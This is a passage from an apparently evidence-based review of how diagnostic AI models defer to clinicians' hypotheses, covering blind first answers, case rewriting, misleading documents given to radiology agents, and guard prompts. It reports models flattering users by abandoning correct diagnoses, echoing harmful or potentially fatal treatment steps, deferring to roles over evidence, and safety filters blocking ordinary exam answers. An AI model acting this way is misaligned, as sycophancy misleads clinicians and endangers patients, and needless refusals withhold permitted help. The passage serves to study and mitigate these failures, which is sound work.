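However, VIPER's lead over the expert role is doubtful because it depends on one figure. The main results give 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the paper's breakdown by type of pressure gives 18.8% for the same model. With the lower figure, VIPER's average would also be 35.8%.

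VIPER was also weakest when the message suggested a specific wrong option, which is the kind of pressure most like a clinician's hypothesis. Its average resistance was 17.7% in that case, compared with 20.3% against an expert's rebuke and 55.0% against warnings about the consequences of a mistake. GPT-4o was an exception, with 77.1% resistance to suggested wrong options, but its scores in the breakdown are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from just 35 questions per type.

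Xu and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Pressure raised average attention to the social text from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER lowered it to 0.052. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it almost as much, to 0.054, but reversed far fewer failures, so attention is probably only part of the explanation. In some specialist medical models, VIPER did worse than the expert role. The researchers think that the filtering step in these models left out image findings that conflicted with the user's message.

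### What rewriting can cost

Rewriting a case can change a model's answer in unwanted ways, even if the rewrite keeps every finding. The main experiment in *Green Shielding* used 2,697 messages from patients asking doctors on a consultation website for a diagnosis. A model rewrote each message as a short, neutral, third-person case description, a step Li and colleagues call neutralisation. Five models then answered both versions.

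Three stronger models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) built the reference lists, and a diagnosis went on a list if at least two of them proposed it. Each case had a list of plausible diagnoses and two shorter lists drawn from it, one of highly likely diagnoses and one of dangerous diagnoses that a doctor should consider. Plausibility is the share of a model's diagnoses that appear on the plausible list. Coverage is the share of a shorter list that the model mentions. The table gives each measure before and after neutralisation:

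| Model | Plausibility (%) | Coverage of highly likely diagnoses (%) | Coverage of dangerous diagnoses (%) | Diagnoses per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4 → 86.6 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 32.6 → 26.6 | 4.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1 → 87.9 | 74.3 → 50.8 | 44.3 → 25.3 | 7.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 → 84.2 | 67.9 → 54.5 | 34.0 → 28.5 | 4.6 → 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1 → 86.5 | 65.5 → 50.1 | 33.3 → 26.2 | 4.6 → 3.5 |
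| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 → 82.9 | 65.2 → 47.0 | 27.4 → 24.9 | 4.7 → 3.6 |

The answers became shorter. On average, their plausibility rose by 3.6 points, but their coverage of highly likely diagnoses fell by 16.7 points and their coverage of dangerous ones by 8.0 points. For the man with chest pain, the lost coverage would matter more than the gain in plausibility, because aortic dissection would be on the dangerous list.

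Much of the loss may come from the new question, though. The rewriter ended every case with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and was told not to ask for a list. A model asked this question will naturally name fewer conditions, and GPT-5-mini, whose answers shortened the most, also lost the most coverage. Asking for three to seven diagnoses might avoid the problem, but the researchers didn't test that. When they told GPT-4.1-mini to include dangerous conditions after neutralisation, coverage of those conditions rose, but the average answer grew from 3.8 to 8.4 diagnoses.

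The experiment is weaker evidence about removing hypotheses because the rewriter kept patients' guesses and only rephrased them as something "the patient wonders". Neutralising only the guesses and irrelevant details hardly changed the results. Changing the tone or the format of the request had larger effects.

Neutralisation also made the models' answers sound more certain. A statement that there was too little information for a diagnosis appeared in 63.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to the original messages and 14.6% of its answers to the rewritten ones. The rewritten cases contained no more information, but a tidy clinical summary probably looks more complete than a worried patient's message. A rewriter for clinical use should therefore list what is missing, such as the blood pressure in the second arm.

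The coverage figures depend on how good the reference lists are. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 50 cases and agreed that 20% of the lists of dangerous diagnoses were missing at least one condition. Low coverage also doesn't always mean poor advice. The doctors who originally replied to the patients named 2.2 diagnoses on average and covered only 16.7% of the dangerous ones.

### Misleading facts in documents

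A filter that removes opinions will let through a false statement that looks like a finding. For the man with chest pain, this could be an incorrect note in a transfer letter that his blood pressure was the same in both arms.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested the effect of misleading statements on six AI agents in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents, models that can use software tools to look up documents and write entries, prepared radiology paperwork for 48 invented cases, such as a summary of a finding and of who had been told about it. For 43 of the cases, the team made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Other documents contained an old scan result that could pass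 for a current one, or a description that contradicted the radiology department's own report.

The main outcome was a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care. Without extra safeguards, agents made at least one such error in 14.9% of runs on the clean cases and 25.0% on the misleading ones. The team then added two kinds of check that ran whenever an agent tried to save or send something. Eleven fixed rules tested whether, for example, the cited document was current and belonged to the right patient. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then judged whether the sources supported the entry.

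Across clean and misleading cases, the error rate was 19.4% without checks, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with both checks. The improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance. With both checks, 17.4% of runs on misleading cases still had a high-severity error. The pooled figures imply a rate of about 10% on clean cases, so the gap between misleading and clean cases shrank only from about 10 points to 7 or 8. The checks mostly reduced errors in general and gave little specific protection against misleading statements.

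The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs on misleading cases, equally often whether or not they went on to make an error. Of the wrong statements they wrote, 58% cited it as the source. The rules could do little about this, because a letter that names the wrong side can still be a current document about the right patient. The model-based check caught more errors but also caused many false alarms. With both checks on, 68% of the blocked actions were correct. Replacing Gemma with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't reduce errors further in the two agents the team tested.

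Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging statements that conflict with another source. That would catch the false letter about the man's blood pressure only if the hospital had measured both arms itself, because otherwise no other source would contradict the letter.

### Deleting a previous diagnosis or marking it as unconfirmed

The main objection to deleting diagnoses is that they are often evidence. If a scan five years ago showed that the man's aorta was enlarged, that diagnosis may be the most useful line in his record. Even the clinic's diagnosis of a heart attack could rest on a heart tracing that never reached the hospital. In one of the radiology cases, the agent had to adopt a correct outside report, and it would have failed if a filter had deleted all outside opinions.

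A common-sense rule is to keep a diagnosis if the record also contains the test that established it. The usual suggestion for other diagnoses is to mark them as unconfirmed instead of deleting them, for example "the clinic suspected a heart attack; no confirming test on record".

The closest test of this is Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026). They took real records from 300 hospital admissions and had one model add a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then summarised each hospital stay. The added diagnosis reached the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. The summaries almost always still described it as possible, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed.

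So the idea spread even though the label remained. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record didn't support the added diagnosis in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

Labels may be less durable elsewhere. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents and found that the models often kept less than half of the original expressions of uncertainty. Their benchmark distinguishes five levels of certainty, so it also detects changes smaller than a shift from possible to confirmed. A rewriting step that summarises the record could therefore blur the label meant to protect the model.

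It is also unclear whether tentative wording makes a hypothesis less influential. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users sounded certain, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a test of 106 models, found more agreement when users sounded unsure. None of these experiments tested whether labelling a hypothesis as unconfirmed or deleting it leads to more accurate diagnoses. Until one does, it is safer to leave an unconfirmed diagnosis of the current illness out of the first question and let the clinician raise it afterwards.

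## Showing the clinician's hypothesis after the model has answered

After a blind consultation, the clinician and the model may disagree. The model should usually see the clinician's hypothesis then, because the model is sometimes wrong and the clinician may know things that the written case left out, such as how ill the man with chest pain looks or what a heart tracing at the urgent care clinic showed.

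The reveal step is this later stage, at which the model sees the clinician's hypothesis and someone compares the two views.

### Why the order matters to the pair

The patient's care depends on what the clinician and the model find between them. The model adds nothing by repeating a diagnosis the clinician has already considered, such as aortic dissection, but only the model can supply one the clinician has missed. With misleading input, GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of cases, down from 75.5%. Showing it the clinician's list first therefore means it catches about 10 fewer diagnoses in every 100 cases the clinician has missed.

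Let p be the share of cases in which the clinician's list contains the right diagnosis. With B and A as before, the chance that the clinician's list or the model's contains it is p + (1 − p)B if the model answers blind, and p + (1 − p)A if it sees the clinician's list first. The difference is (1 − p)(B − A). If clinicians list the right diagnosis 70% of the time, having GPT-5 answer blind puts the right diagnosis on at least one list for about three more patients in every 100.

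This formula leaves out the large benefit of expert input because that benefit comes entirely from cases in which the clinician already had the diagnosis. The earlier break-even figures, such as 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, were based on the model's list alone. When the clinician and model are considered together, a blind first answer doesn't make them less likely to include the diagnosis, as long as B is at least as high as A. It can still give the clinician less help with ranking, but the reveal step can restore that help. The formula also counts a rescue whenever the diagnosis is on the model's list, so it overcounts rescues if clinicians dismiss correct suggestions.

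### How the reveal step works

The clinician first writes down their own list, ideally before reading the model's. The software keeps the model's saved differential on the screen, unedited, and puts the two lists side by side with the source of each item. The model then gives the evidence for and against every diagnosis, including its own. It may change its ranking, but only by naming a finding that justifies the change. The request could read:

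> Here are your saved differential and my own list. Do not change either list. For every diagnosis on either list, give the findings that support it and the findings that count against it or that it does not explain. If you would now rank the diagnoses differently, name the finding that justifies the change, and do not count my opinion as a finding.

For the man with chest pain, the result might look like this:

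| Diagnosis | Source | Evidence for | Evidence against or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | Model | Sudden, tearing pain; different blood pressures in the two arms | Nothing recorded; no scan yet |
| Heart attack | Both | Chest pain; raised troponin | Difference between the arms |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) | Model | Sudden chest pain; can raise troponin | Difference between the arms |

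The model should move heart attack up if the clinician replies that a repeat measurement showed no difference between the arms, because that is a new finding, but it should keep its ranking if the clinician replies only that they have seen many cases like this.

This rule is stricter than probability theory requires, because a reliable person's opinion is evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with an ideal reasoner that combines its own confidence with an adviser's known accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the reasoner is 80% sure of dissection, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says heart attack. The reasoner's confidence in dissection should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If the adviser is right 90%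 of the time, it should fall to 31%, and the reasoner should switch.

The rule is stricter because the clinician already holds the opinion. If the model's answer moves toward it and the clinician takes the move as confirmation, the clinician has counted one opinion twice.

The same experiment gives some support for keeping the first answer visible. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities and then received advice attributed to another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original choice and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. With the answer hidden, some of the changes were random variation between runs. A visible answer protects mistakes as well as correct answers. When the advice contradicted the model, its confidence moved further than the ideal reasoner's would have. Recalling city latitudes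 is very different from diagnosis, so these figures are at best a hint about how a clinical model would behave.

### The synthesis table in the trial

Everett and colleagues built a reveal step of this kind into their customised GPT-4. After its own analysis, the model had to combine its findings with the clinician's in a table. The table listed the candidate diagnoses, labelled each as coming from the AI, the clinician or both, and gave a short critique with supporting and conflicting evidence. The model then invited the clinician to discuss the differences. In the second-opinion arm, the table was meant to appear straight after the model's recommendations, while clinicians in the AI-first arm could ask for it later.

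In 10% of second-opinion cases, the model omitted the table even though its standing instructions required it, so the clinician had to find the disagreements unaided. Ordinary software that builds the table from two saved lists would avoid this failure because it doesn't depend on a model following a long set of instructions.

The label "both" is ambiguous because, in each arm, one side saw the other's answers before giving its own. It could mean that two analyses reached the same answer or that one side copied the other. The label is evidence of independent agreement only if each side saves its list before seeing the other's.

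Showing the evidence at least lets clinicians check the model's facts. One participant noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, and the model withdrew the claim. In the second-opinion arm, clinicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12, but the trial can't separate the effect of the table from that of the model's list.

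### Whether the first answer survives a challenge

A reveal step is useful only if the model can tell a good objection from a bad one. Lopez and colleagues tested this using conversations in which the model's differential contained the correct diagnosis. They asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then challenged its choice once, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the main comparison, the clinician gave five supporting reasons from the case. The model then kept or revised its diagnosis.

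Corrigibility is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a right argument. Resilience is the share of right answers that it keeps after a wrong argument. The table gives corrigibility beside the opposite of resilience, the share of right answers that the model abandoned:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 97.0 |
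| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning versions | 26.3–27.5 | 5.6–7.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 11.9 | 6.6 |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning accepted few and rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct ones. Without reasoning, GPT-5 was much easier both to correct and to mislead.

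Resilience probably matters more than corrigibility for the clinician and model as a pair. When only the clinician is right, the pair already has the diagnosis, so correcting the model adds little. The pair loses the correct diagnosis if the model defers when only the model is right. The exception is when a model's persistent wrong answer leads the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis, which this experiment could not test because it involved no real clinicians. Saving the model's first differential limits the damage in either case. For example, GPT-4o may drop aortic dissection when the clinician objects, but the diagnosis remains on its first list.

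The two rates also give a rough estimate of how much more confident a clinician should be when a model accepts their diagnosis. GPT-4o was only 1.03 times as likely to accept a right argument as a wrong one, while for GPT-5 with reasoning the ratio was about 4. A clinician who is still 70% sure of a diagnosis after seeing the model disagree should therefore be about 71% sure if GPT-4o then accepts it, and about 90% sure if GPT-5 with reasoning does. This arithmetic ignores cases in which the clinician and the model are both wrong, and it combines rates from different sets of cases, so only the contrast between the models is reliable.

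When the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, some models became more likely to abandon a right answer and others less likely. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 45.7% of its right answers when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only named the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that this model may examine explicit reasons more critically and treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, but they didn't test this. Requiring clinicians to always explain their hypothesis would therefore help with some models and do harm with others.

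The plausibility of the wrong diagnosis had a more consistent effect. In 20 of the 21 configurations, models gave way most often to a diagnosis that was hard to dismiss in the published discussion, and less often to one that the findings contradicted or that only an inexperienced clinician would suggest. Even GPT-4o showed some of this pattern, giving way at rates of 97.0%, 88.8% and 78.5% respectively. For the man with chest pain, a heart attack would be in the most persuasive group because the troponin result supports it.

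These results are an imperfect test of the reveal step because the challenged conversations came from the expert-input condition, in which each model saw a clinician's list that included the correct diagnosis before first answering. Models might be more or less likely to change an answer they gave blind.

### Other tests of late suggestions

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models responded to wrong suggestions placed either in an exam question or after the model had answered it. Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking off, scored 91.2% with no suggestion, 89.3% on average with a suggestion in the question, and 48.6% with one after its answer. GPT-4.1 changed little, scoring 92.5%, 92.1% and 89.5% in the same conditions. The early and late suggestions were worded differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But for a model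 like Claude Sonnet 4, asking first protects only the answer saved before the clinician's suggestion, and a wrong suggestion can still influence later answers in the conversation.

The request that reveals the clinician's hypothesis also needs careful wording. When the follow-up only asked Claude Sonnet 4 to identify and remove unsupported assumptions, without suggesting any answer, its accuracy still fell to 69.6%. Asking for the evidence on named diagnoses is probably safer than generally inviting the model to reconsider, though Manczak and colleagues didn't compare the two.

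Repeated objections change more diagnoses. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to diagnose 897 published cases and then sent four increasingly sceptical messages. GPT-5 kept 83.3% of its diagnoses to the end and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 16.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed more than half of its diagnoses after the first message, which expressed only mild confusion. The researchers had turned off Claude Sonnet 4.5's extended thinking and limited its answers to 300 tokens (a few hundred words at most), which may have made it easier to sway. They also counted every change, including changes from wrong to right.

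Kim and colleagues did separate right answers from wrong ones on yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Most models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones on these questions. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. A long argument with the model is therefore a poor way to find out who is right, and one round of comparison should normally be enough.

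A newer model was better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models first rejected a wrong option by answering "none of the above" and then received one more suggestion. Across three medical question sets, GPT-5.2 adopted 89% to 93% of the correct suggestions and 4% to 21% of the wrong ones. Qwen3 32B adopted about half of each, so its agreement did not indicate whether a suggestion was correct. When GPT-5.2 began with the correct answer and then received a series of wrong alternatives, its final accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower than when it saw all the options at once.

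This is the most encouraging evidence for the reveal step, because it shows that a model can accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. However, the suggestions were worded neutrally ("consider this alternative option") and weren't attributed to a clinician, and the correct answer was always one of a few listed options. The man's clinician would put more pressure on the model than these suggestions did.

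### Does combining the two views bring anchoring back?

Lopez and colleagues' warning about combining human and machine views applies to what the model writes after it sees the clinician's hypothesis. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both abandoned many correct answers after someone proposed a different one. But the share of correct answers abandoned ranges from almost none to almost all.

None of these experiments measured the synthesis. The challenge tests required one final diagnosis, and the counts of overlapping diagnoses excluded the joint summary. So it is unknown how often a combined table drops or demotes a correct diagnosis that only the model had proposed.

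The closest evidence comes from systems in which several copies of a model play medical specialists and then merge their opinions. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases handled by such systems. In 28.8% of them, the final reasoning gave weight to a participant's role instead of the evidence, and in 5.1% an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Deference to roles rose from 35.3% of audits at the first synthesis to 68.8% at the third. The auditor was somewhat stricter than the human experts who checked it, so the true rates may be lower. The researchers recommend showing dissenting views directly to clinicians, which supports keeping the two original lists next to any combined one.

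### Matching the workflow to the model

Lopez and colleagues advise health systems to adapt the workflow to the model. If a model agrees easily, clinicians should ask for its differential before sharing their own hypothesis. If a model rarely changes its answer, they should treat that answer as a separate second opinion and not expect much from a discussion.

Asking the first question blind is useful even with models that don't agree easily, because their second opinions are also more useful when they haven't seen the clinician's hypothesis. Differences between models matter more after the hypothesis is revealed. GPT-4o ends up agreeing whether or not the clinician is right, so discussion with it is almost useless as a test of the diagnosis. GPT-5 in a reasoning mode rarely changes its answer, so a change is more informative, but an unchanged answer means little.

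Sorting models into types is also harder than the advice implies. GPT-5 moved from one group toward the other when its reasoning setting changed. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 kept most of its open-ended diagnoses but only 17.4% of its answers to yes/no/maybe questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be classed as moderately or extremely compliant, depending on whether the clinician gave reasons. A hospital would have to repeat the test for each version, setting and type of question. Asking every model blind first is simpler and still works when the hospital has misjudged the model.

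### Who should compare the lists

Software, a second model or a clinician could make the comparison. Software can reliably display both lists, label the sources and mark the items that appear on only one, without favouring either source. But it needs a good dictionary of synonyms to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", and it can't judge which disagreements are dangerous.

A simple rule is to send every disagreement to a person. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which two models read the same medical images and an expert reviews the cases where they don't reach a consensus. The disagreements often involved subtle findings that one model had caught and the other had missed. This kind of comparison provides no protection when both sides make the same mistake. If the clinician and the model both list only a heart attack, the software will report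 perfect agreement.

A second model can handle synonyms and weigh the evidence. It should start in a new conversation and receive the case and both lists in random order, without being told who wrote which, so that it can't favour the clinician or defend its own earlier answer. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement for diagnosis. It would also be hard to judge whether the second model had identified the right disagreements. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

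The clinician has the most information and is responsible for the patient, but is also defending one of the two lists, so an uninvolved colleague would be a better judge. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), panels of senior doctors re-examined the 20 cases in which the models' consensus differed most from an expert panel's diagnosis. They saw both diagnoses and decided between them. A hospital could do this for a few difficult inpatients, but an emergency department can't convene a panel for every patient with chest pain.

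In what is probably the most practical design, software builds the table from the saved lists, so that no item can disappear, and a model fills in the evidence for each row. The clinician then decides what to do about the differences, starting with any dangerous diagnosis that appears on only one list. For the man with chest pain, that means scanning his aorta before anyone gives him blood thinners, even if the clinician and the model disagree about what is wrong with him.

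## Bias warnings and statements of clinician uncertainty

If a clinician has already typed "I think this is a heart attack, agree?", the easiest safeguard is a guard prompt, an added instruction meant to make the model resist a wrong suggestion. The clinician's hypothesis stays in the model's input, so the model can still use it when it is correct.

Researchers have tested five main kinds. For the man with chest pain, they could read:

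| Guard prompt | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Naming the bias | "Clinicians sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early. Judge the suspected heart attack only by the findings." |
| Worked example | "A woman had a swollen, painful calf after a long flight. Her doctor suspected a muscle strain and the model agreed. That was a mistake, because she had a blood clot. Now answer the next case correctly." |
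| Describing the user as inexperienced | "You are assisting an inexperienced clinician who makes many mistakes." |
| Adding the clinician's doubt | "I think this is a heart attack, but I'm unsure and may be wrong. Please analyse the case yourself." |
| Verifying the reasoning first | "Before you answer, check whether the reasoning behind the suspected heart attack is sound." |

Warnings and examples identify the likely mistake in advance. Describing the clinician as inexperienced or unsure makes the suggestion seem less reliable, which could help because models give so much weight to authority. The confident-expert role that Xu and colleagues tested on medical images instead raises the model's own standing. Asking the model to verify the reasoning adds a step before it answers.

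### Warnings and examples on models from 2023

The first large test of guard prompts used models that are now very old. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, created BiasMedQA by adding a sentence that favoured a wrong option to 1,273 multiple-choice questions based on US medical licensing exams. The sentence had seven versions, each modelled on a known bias in doctors. In one version, most colleagues believed the wrong option was correct, and in another, the patient was convinced of it. Six models had to answer with a single letter.

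The team reports that these sentences reduced accuracy by 10% to 26%. That range matches each model's largest loss from a single sentence, which ran from 10.2 points for GPT-4 to 26.2 for PaLM 2. The average loss across all seven sentences ran from 5.4 points for GPT-4 to 20.0 for Llama 2.

The researchers then tried three remedies. "Bias education" gave the model a short warning matched to the biasing sentence. The one-example remedy showed the model another exam question with the same kind of sentence, answered wrongly and labelled as a mistake. The "few-shot" remedy added a second example, answered correctly despite the biasing sentence.

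The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the seven sentences. The averages come from the detailed results in the team's preprint, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024). The published version has different wording for two of the sentences, and some of its gains differ from the preprint's by up to about 1.5 points.

| Model | No biasing sentence | Biasing sentence | With warning | With one example | With two examples |
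|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8 | 44.0 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | 31.1 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9 | 24.3 | 30.1 | mostly blocked | mostly blocked |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| PMC Llama 13B | 33.4 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |

The warning restored 67% of the lost accuracy for GPT-4, 57% for Mixtral, between 31% and 37% for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and only 5% for PMC Llama, a model specialised in medicine.

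Examples helped GPT-4 much more than the warning did. With two examples, it scored higher on the biased questions than it originally had on the unbiased ones, although Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that their remedies did not fully restore accuracy. Part of the gain on biased questions was unrelated to bias, because the examples also raised GPT-4's score on unbiased questions, to 75.7%. But with the examples, the biasing sentences lowered its score by only 0.8 points instead of 5.4.

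Examples worsened the results of Mixtral and PMC Llama. With two examples, Llama 2's accuracy was far below that of random guessing on questions with four or five options, so it must often have been choosing the suggested answer. Weak models may have imitated the mistaken example and ignored the label marking it as a mistake. The examples also stopped some models from answering. Safety filters blocked 94.4% of PaLM 2's answers with one example and 99.5% with two, apparently because they treated the prompts as requests for medical advice.

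The wording of a warning may matter a great deal. One biasing sentence named a wrong answer option as the diagnosis doctors make most often. The matching warning, that "the most common diagnosis is not always the correct one", raised GPT-4's accuracy on those questions from 62.7% to 72.0% and Mixtral's from 37.3% to 47.7%. With a vaguer warning to be mindful of cultural biases, GPT-4 stayed at 68.1% on the questions the warning was meant for, and Mixtral's score fell by three points, which could be due to chance. But each biasing sentence had its own warning, so the experiment can't separate the quality of the warning from the strength of the bias.

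The sentence about colleagues' beliefs, probably the closest to a clinician's hypothesis, lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 62.5%. The warning raised it to 68.7%, and two examples raised it to 74.5%.

These results probably overstate how well the remedies work. The researchers knew which bias each question contained and chose a warning to match, whereas hospital software would have to use a general warning. More importantly, the suggested option was wrong in every biased question, and both examples taught the model that such suggestions were wrong. A model could therefore score well by always rejecting the suggestion. That habit would do harm in a hospital, where clinicians are right more often than not, but BiasMedQA could not measure that harm.

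### Making the clinician sound less reliable

Lopez and colleagues tested guard prompts with both good and bad suggestions by repeating their Case Records experiment on three 2025 models: GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, and Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning.

One guard changed the standing instructions, which now described the user as an "inexperienced clinician that is highly prone to making mistakes". Another opened the clinician's message with a statement of doubt, "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case", followed by a request for an unbiased, independent analysis. The third condition combined the two. The table gives inclusion in percent:

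| Model | Alone | Misled, no guard | Misled, with a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 65.1 | No significant loss with any of the three |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.0 with doubt, 73.6 with both; no significant loss with the inexperienced-clinician description |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.6 | 73.7 | No significant loss with any of the three |

GPT-5 provides the most convincing evidence because it had the largest loss to recover, at 10.4 points. In this experiment, a difference of about 2.5 points was statistically significant. If the same holds for GPT-5, each guard must have restored at least roughly three-quarters of that loss. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.9 points, so its loss could have stopped being significant after anything from a partial recovery to a complete one.

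With a guard prompt, all three models still gained about as much from an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, both in how often they included that diagnosis and in how often they ranked it first. Deleting the list would have lost that gain, though this advantage of guard prompts matters less when the clinician keeps a separate list.

The guards improved ranking less. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were misled, they put the correct diagnosis first about as often with a guard as without one. So with a guard, GPT-5 might keep aortic dissection on its list for the man with chest pain but still rank heart attack first.

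Under misleading input, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top-ranked accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.0% with the doubt statement, 42.2% with both guards and 40.3% when the clinician was described as inexperienced. Lopez and colleagues report that the first two figures were significantly below the model's unaided rate but the third was not. This would be odd if all three were compared with the same unaided rate, because the lowest figure should show the largest shortfall. Each guard may have had its own comparison run, or the two higher figures may have been above the unaided rate. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked the correct diagnosis first less often with the doubt statement than it did unaided.

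### Which part of the guard does the work?

In the doubt statement, the clinician admits to possible errors and asks the model not to let the clinician's reasoning affect its conclusions. Lopez and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

Some evidence suggests that the clinician's apparent reliability matters most. The original standing instructions already told the models to work independently and not mimic the clinician, yet GPT-5 still lost 10.4 points. Describing the clinician as inexperienced removed the significant loss in all three models without adding a new request for independence. But the request in the doubt statement may also have contributed, because it was more forceful than the one in the standing instructions and appeared right next to the clinician's list. Other studies have found conflicting results on whether models agree more with users who sound certain or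 unsure. A run with the admission of doubt but not the request would help show how much the clinician's apparent reliability matters.

The study's supplementary material also contains a puzzling discrepancy between sample messages for one case, in which the correct diagnosis was pernicious anaemia. The ordinary misleading message omits that diagnosis and proposes harmful steps, but the version with the doubt statement includes the diagnosis and the expert's own next steps. If the experiment had used messages like this, the doubt statement would appear to work simply because the misleading content was gone.

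The results suggest this is a copying mistake in the document. If the clinician's list had contained the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.5's inclusion rate should have been close to the 89.8% it reached with expert input, but it was 73.0%. Describing the clinician as inexperienced also worked without changing the clinician's message. Anyone who plans to rely on the doubt statement should still check the original inputs or repeat the test.

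### Harmful next steps

Lopez and colleagues also measured how often the models echoed the harmful next steps in the misleading input, such as starting high-dose steroids before a diagnosis. Clinicians had rated the potential harm of each step on a World Health Organization scale from mild to death. The researchers counted a step as echoed if the model endorsed it in at least one of its 20 answers to a case, and as consistently echoed if it did so in more than half of them.

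The table gives the average percentage of harmful steps across the three models. The figures with a guard appear to be averages over all three guard conditions.

| Potential harm | Echoed at least once, no guard → guard | Echoed in most answers, no guard → guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1 → 20.7 | 23.2 → 2.8 |
| Moderate | 53.5 → 19.0 | 24.2 → 1.2 |
| Severe | 31.1 → 23.5 | 7.7 → 0.5 |
| Death | 29.6 → 23.5 | 3.7 → 2.9 |

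Guard prompts almost eliminated consistent echoing of mild, moderate and severe steps. They were much less effective at preventing a severe or potentially fatal step from appearing at least once in 20 answers. A clinician who asks once sees only one answer, so the risk in a single consultation is lower than the risk across all 20. But even a rare repetition matters for a step that could kill the patient, such as giving blood thinners to the man with a torn aorta.

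The averages combine models that responded very differently to the guards. Every guard reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's echoing to 18% or less at each level of harm, and the model no longer consistently echoed any potentially fatal step. The guards were less effective for GPT-5, which echoed 47.5% of severe steps at least once without a guard and between 39.3% and 47.5% with one. For potentially fatal steps, the figure was 40.7% without a guard and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

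That range rests on very few steps. The percentages imply a total of 27 potentially fatal steps, of which GPT-5 echoed 11 without a guard and between 10 and 14 with one. The data therefore give no good reason to think that a guard made GPT-5 more dangerous, or to rely on one to block the worst advice. GPT-5 may also have proposed some of these steps without the clinician's influence, in which case no safeguard against deference would remove them.

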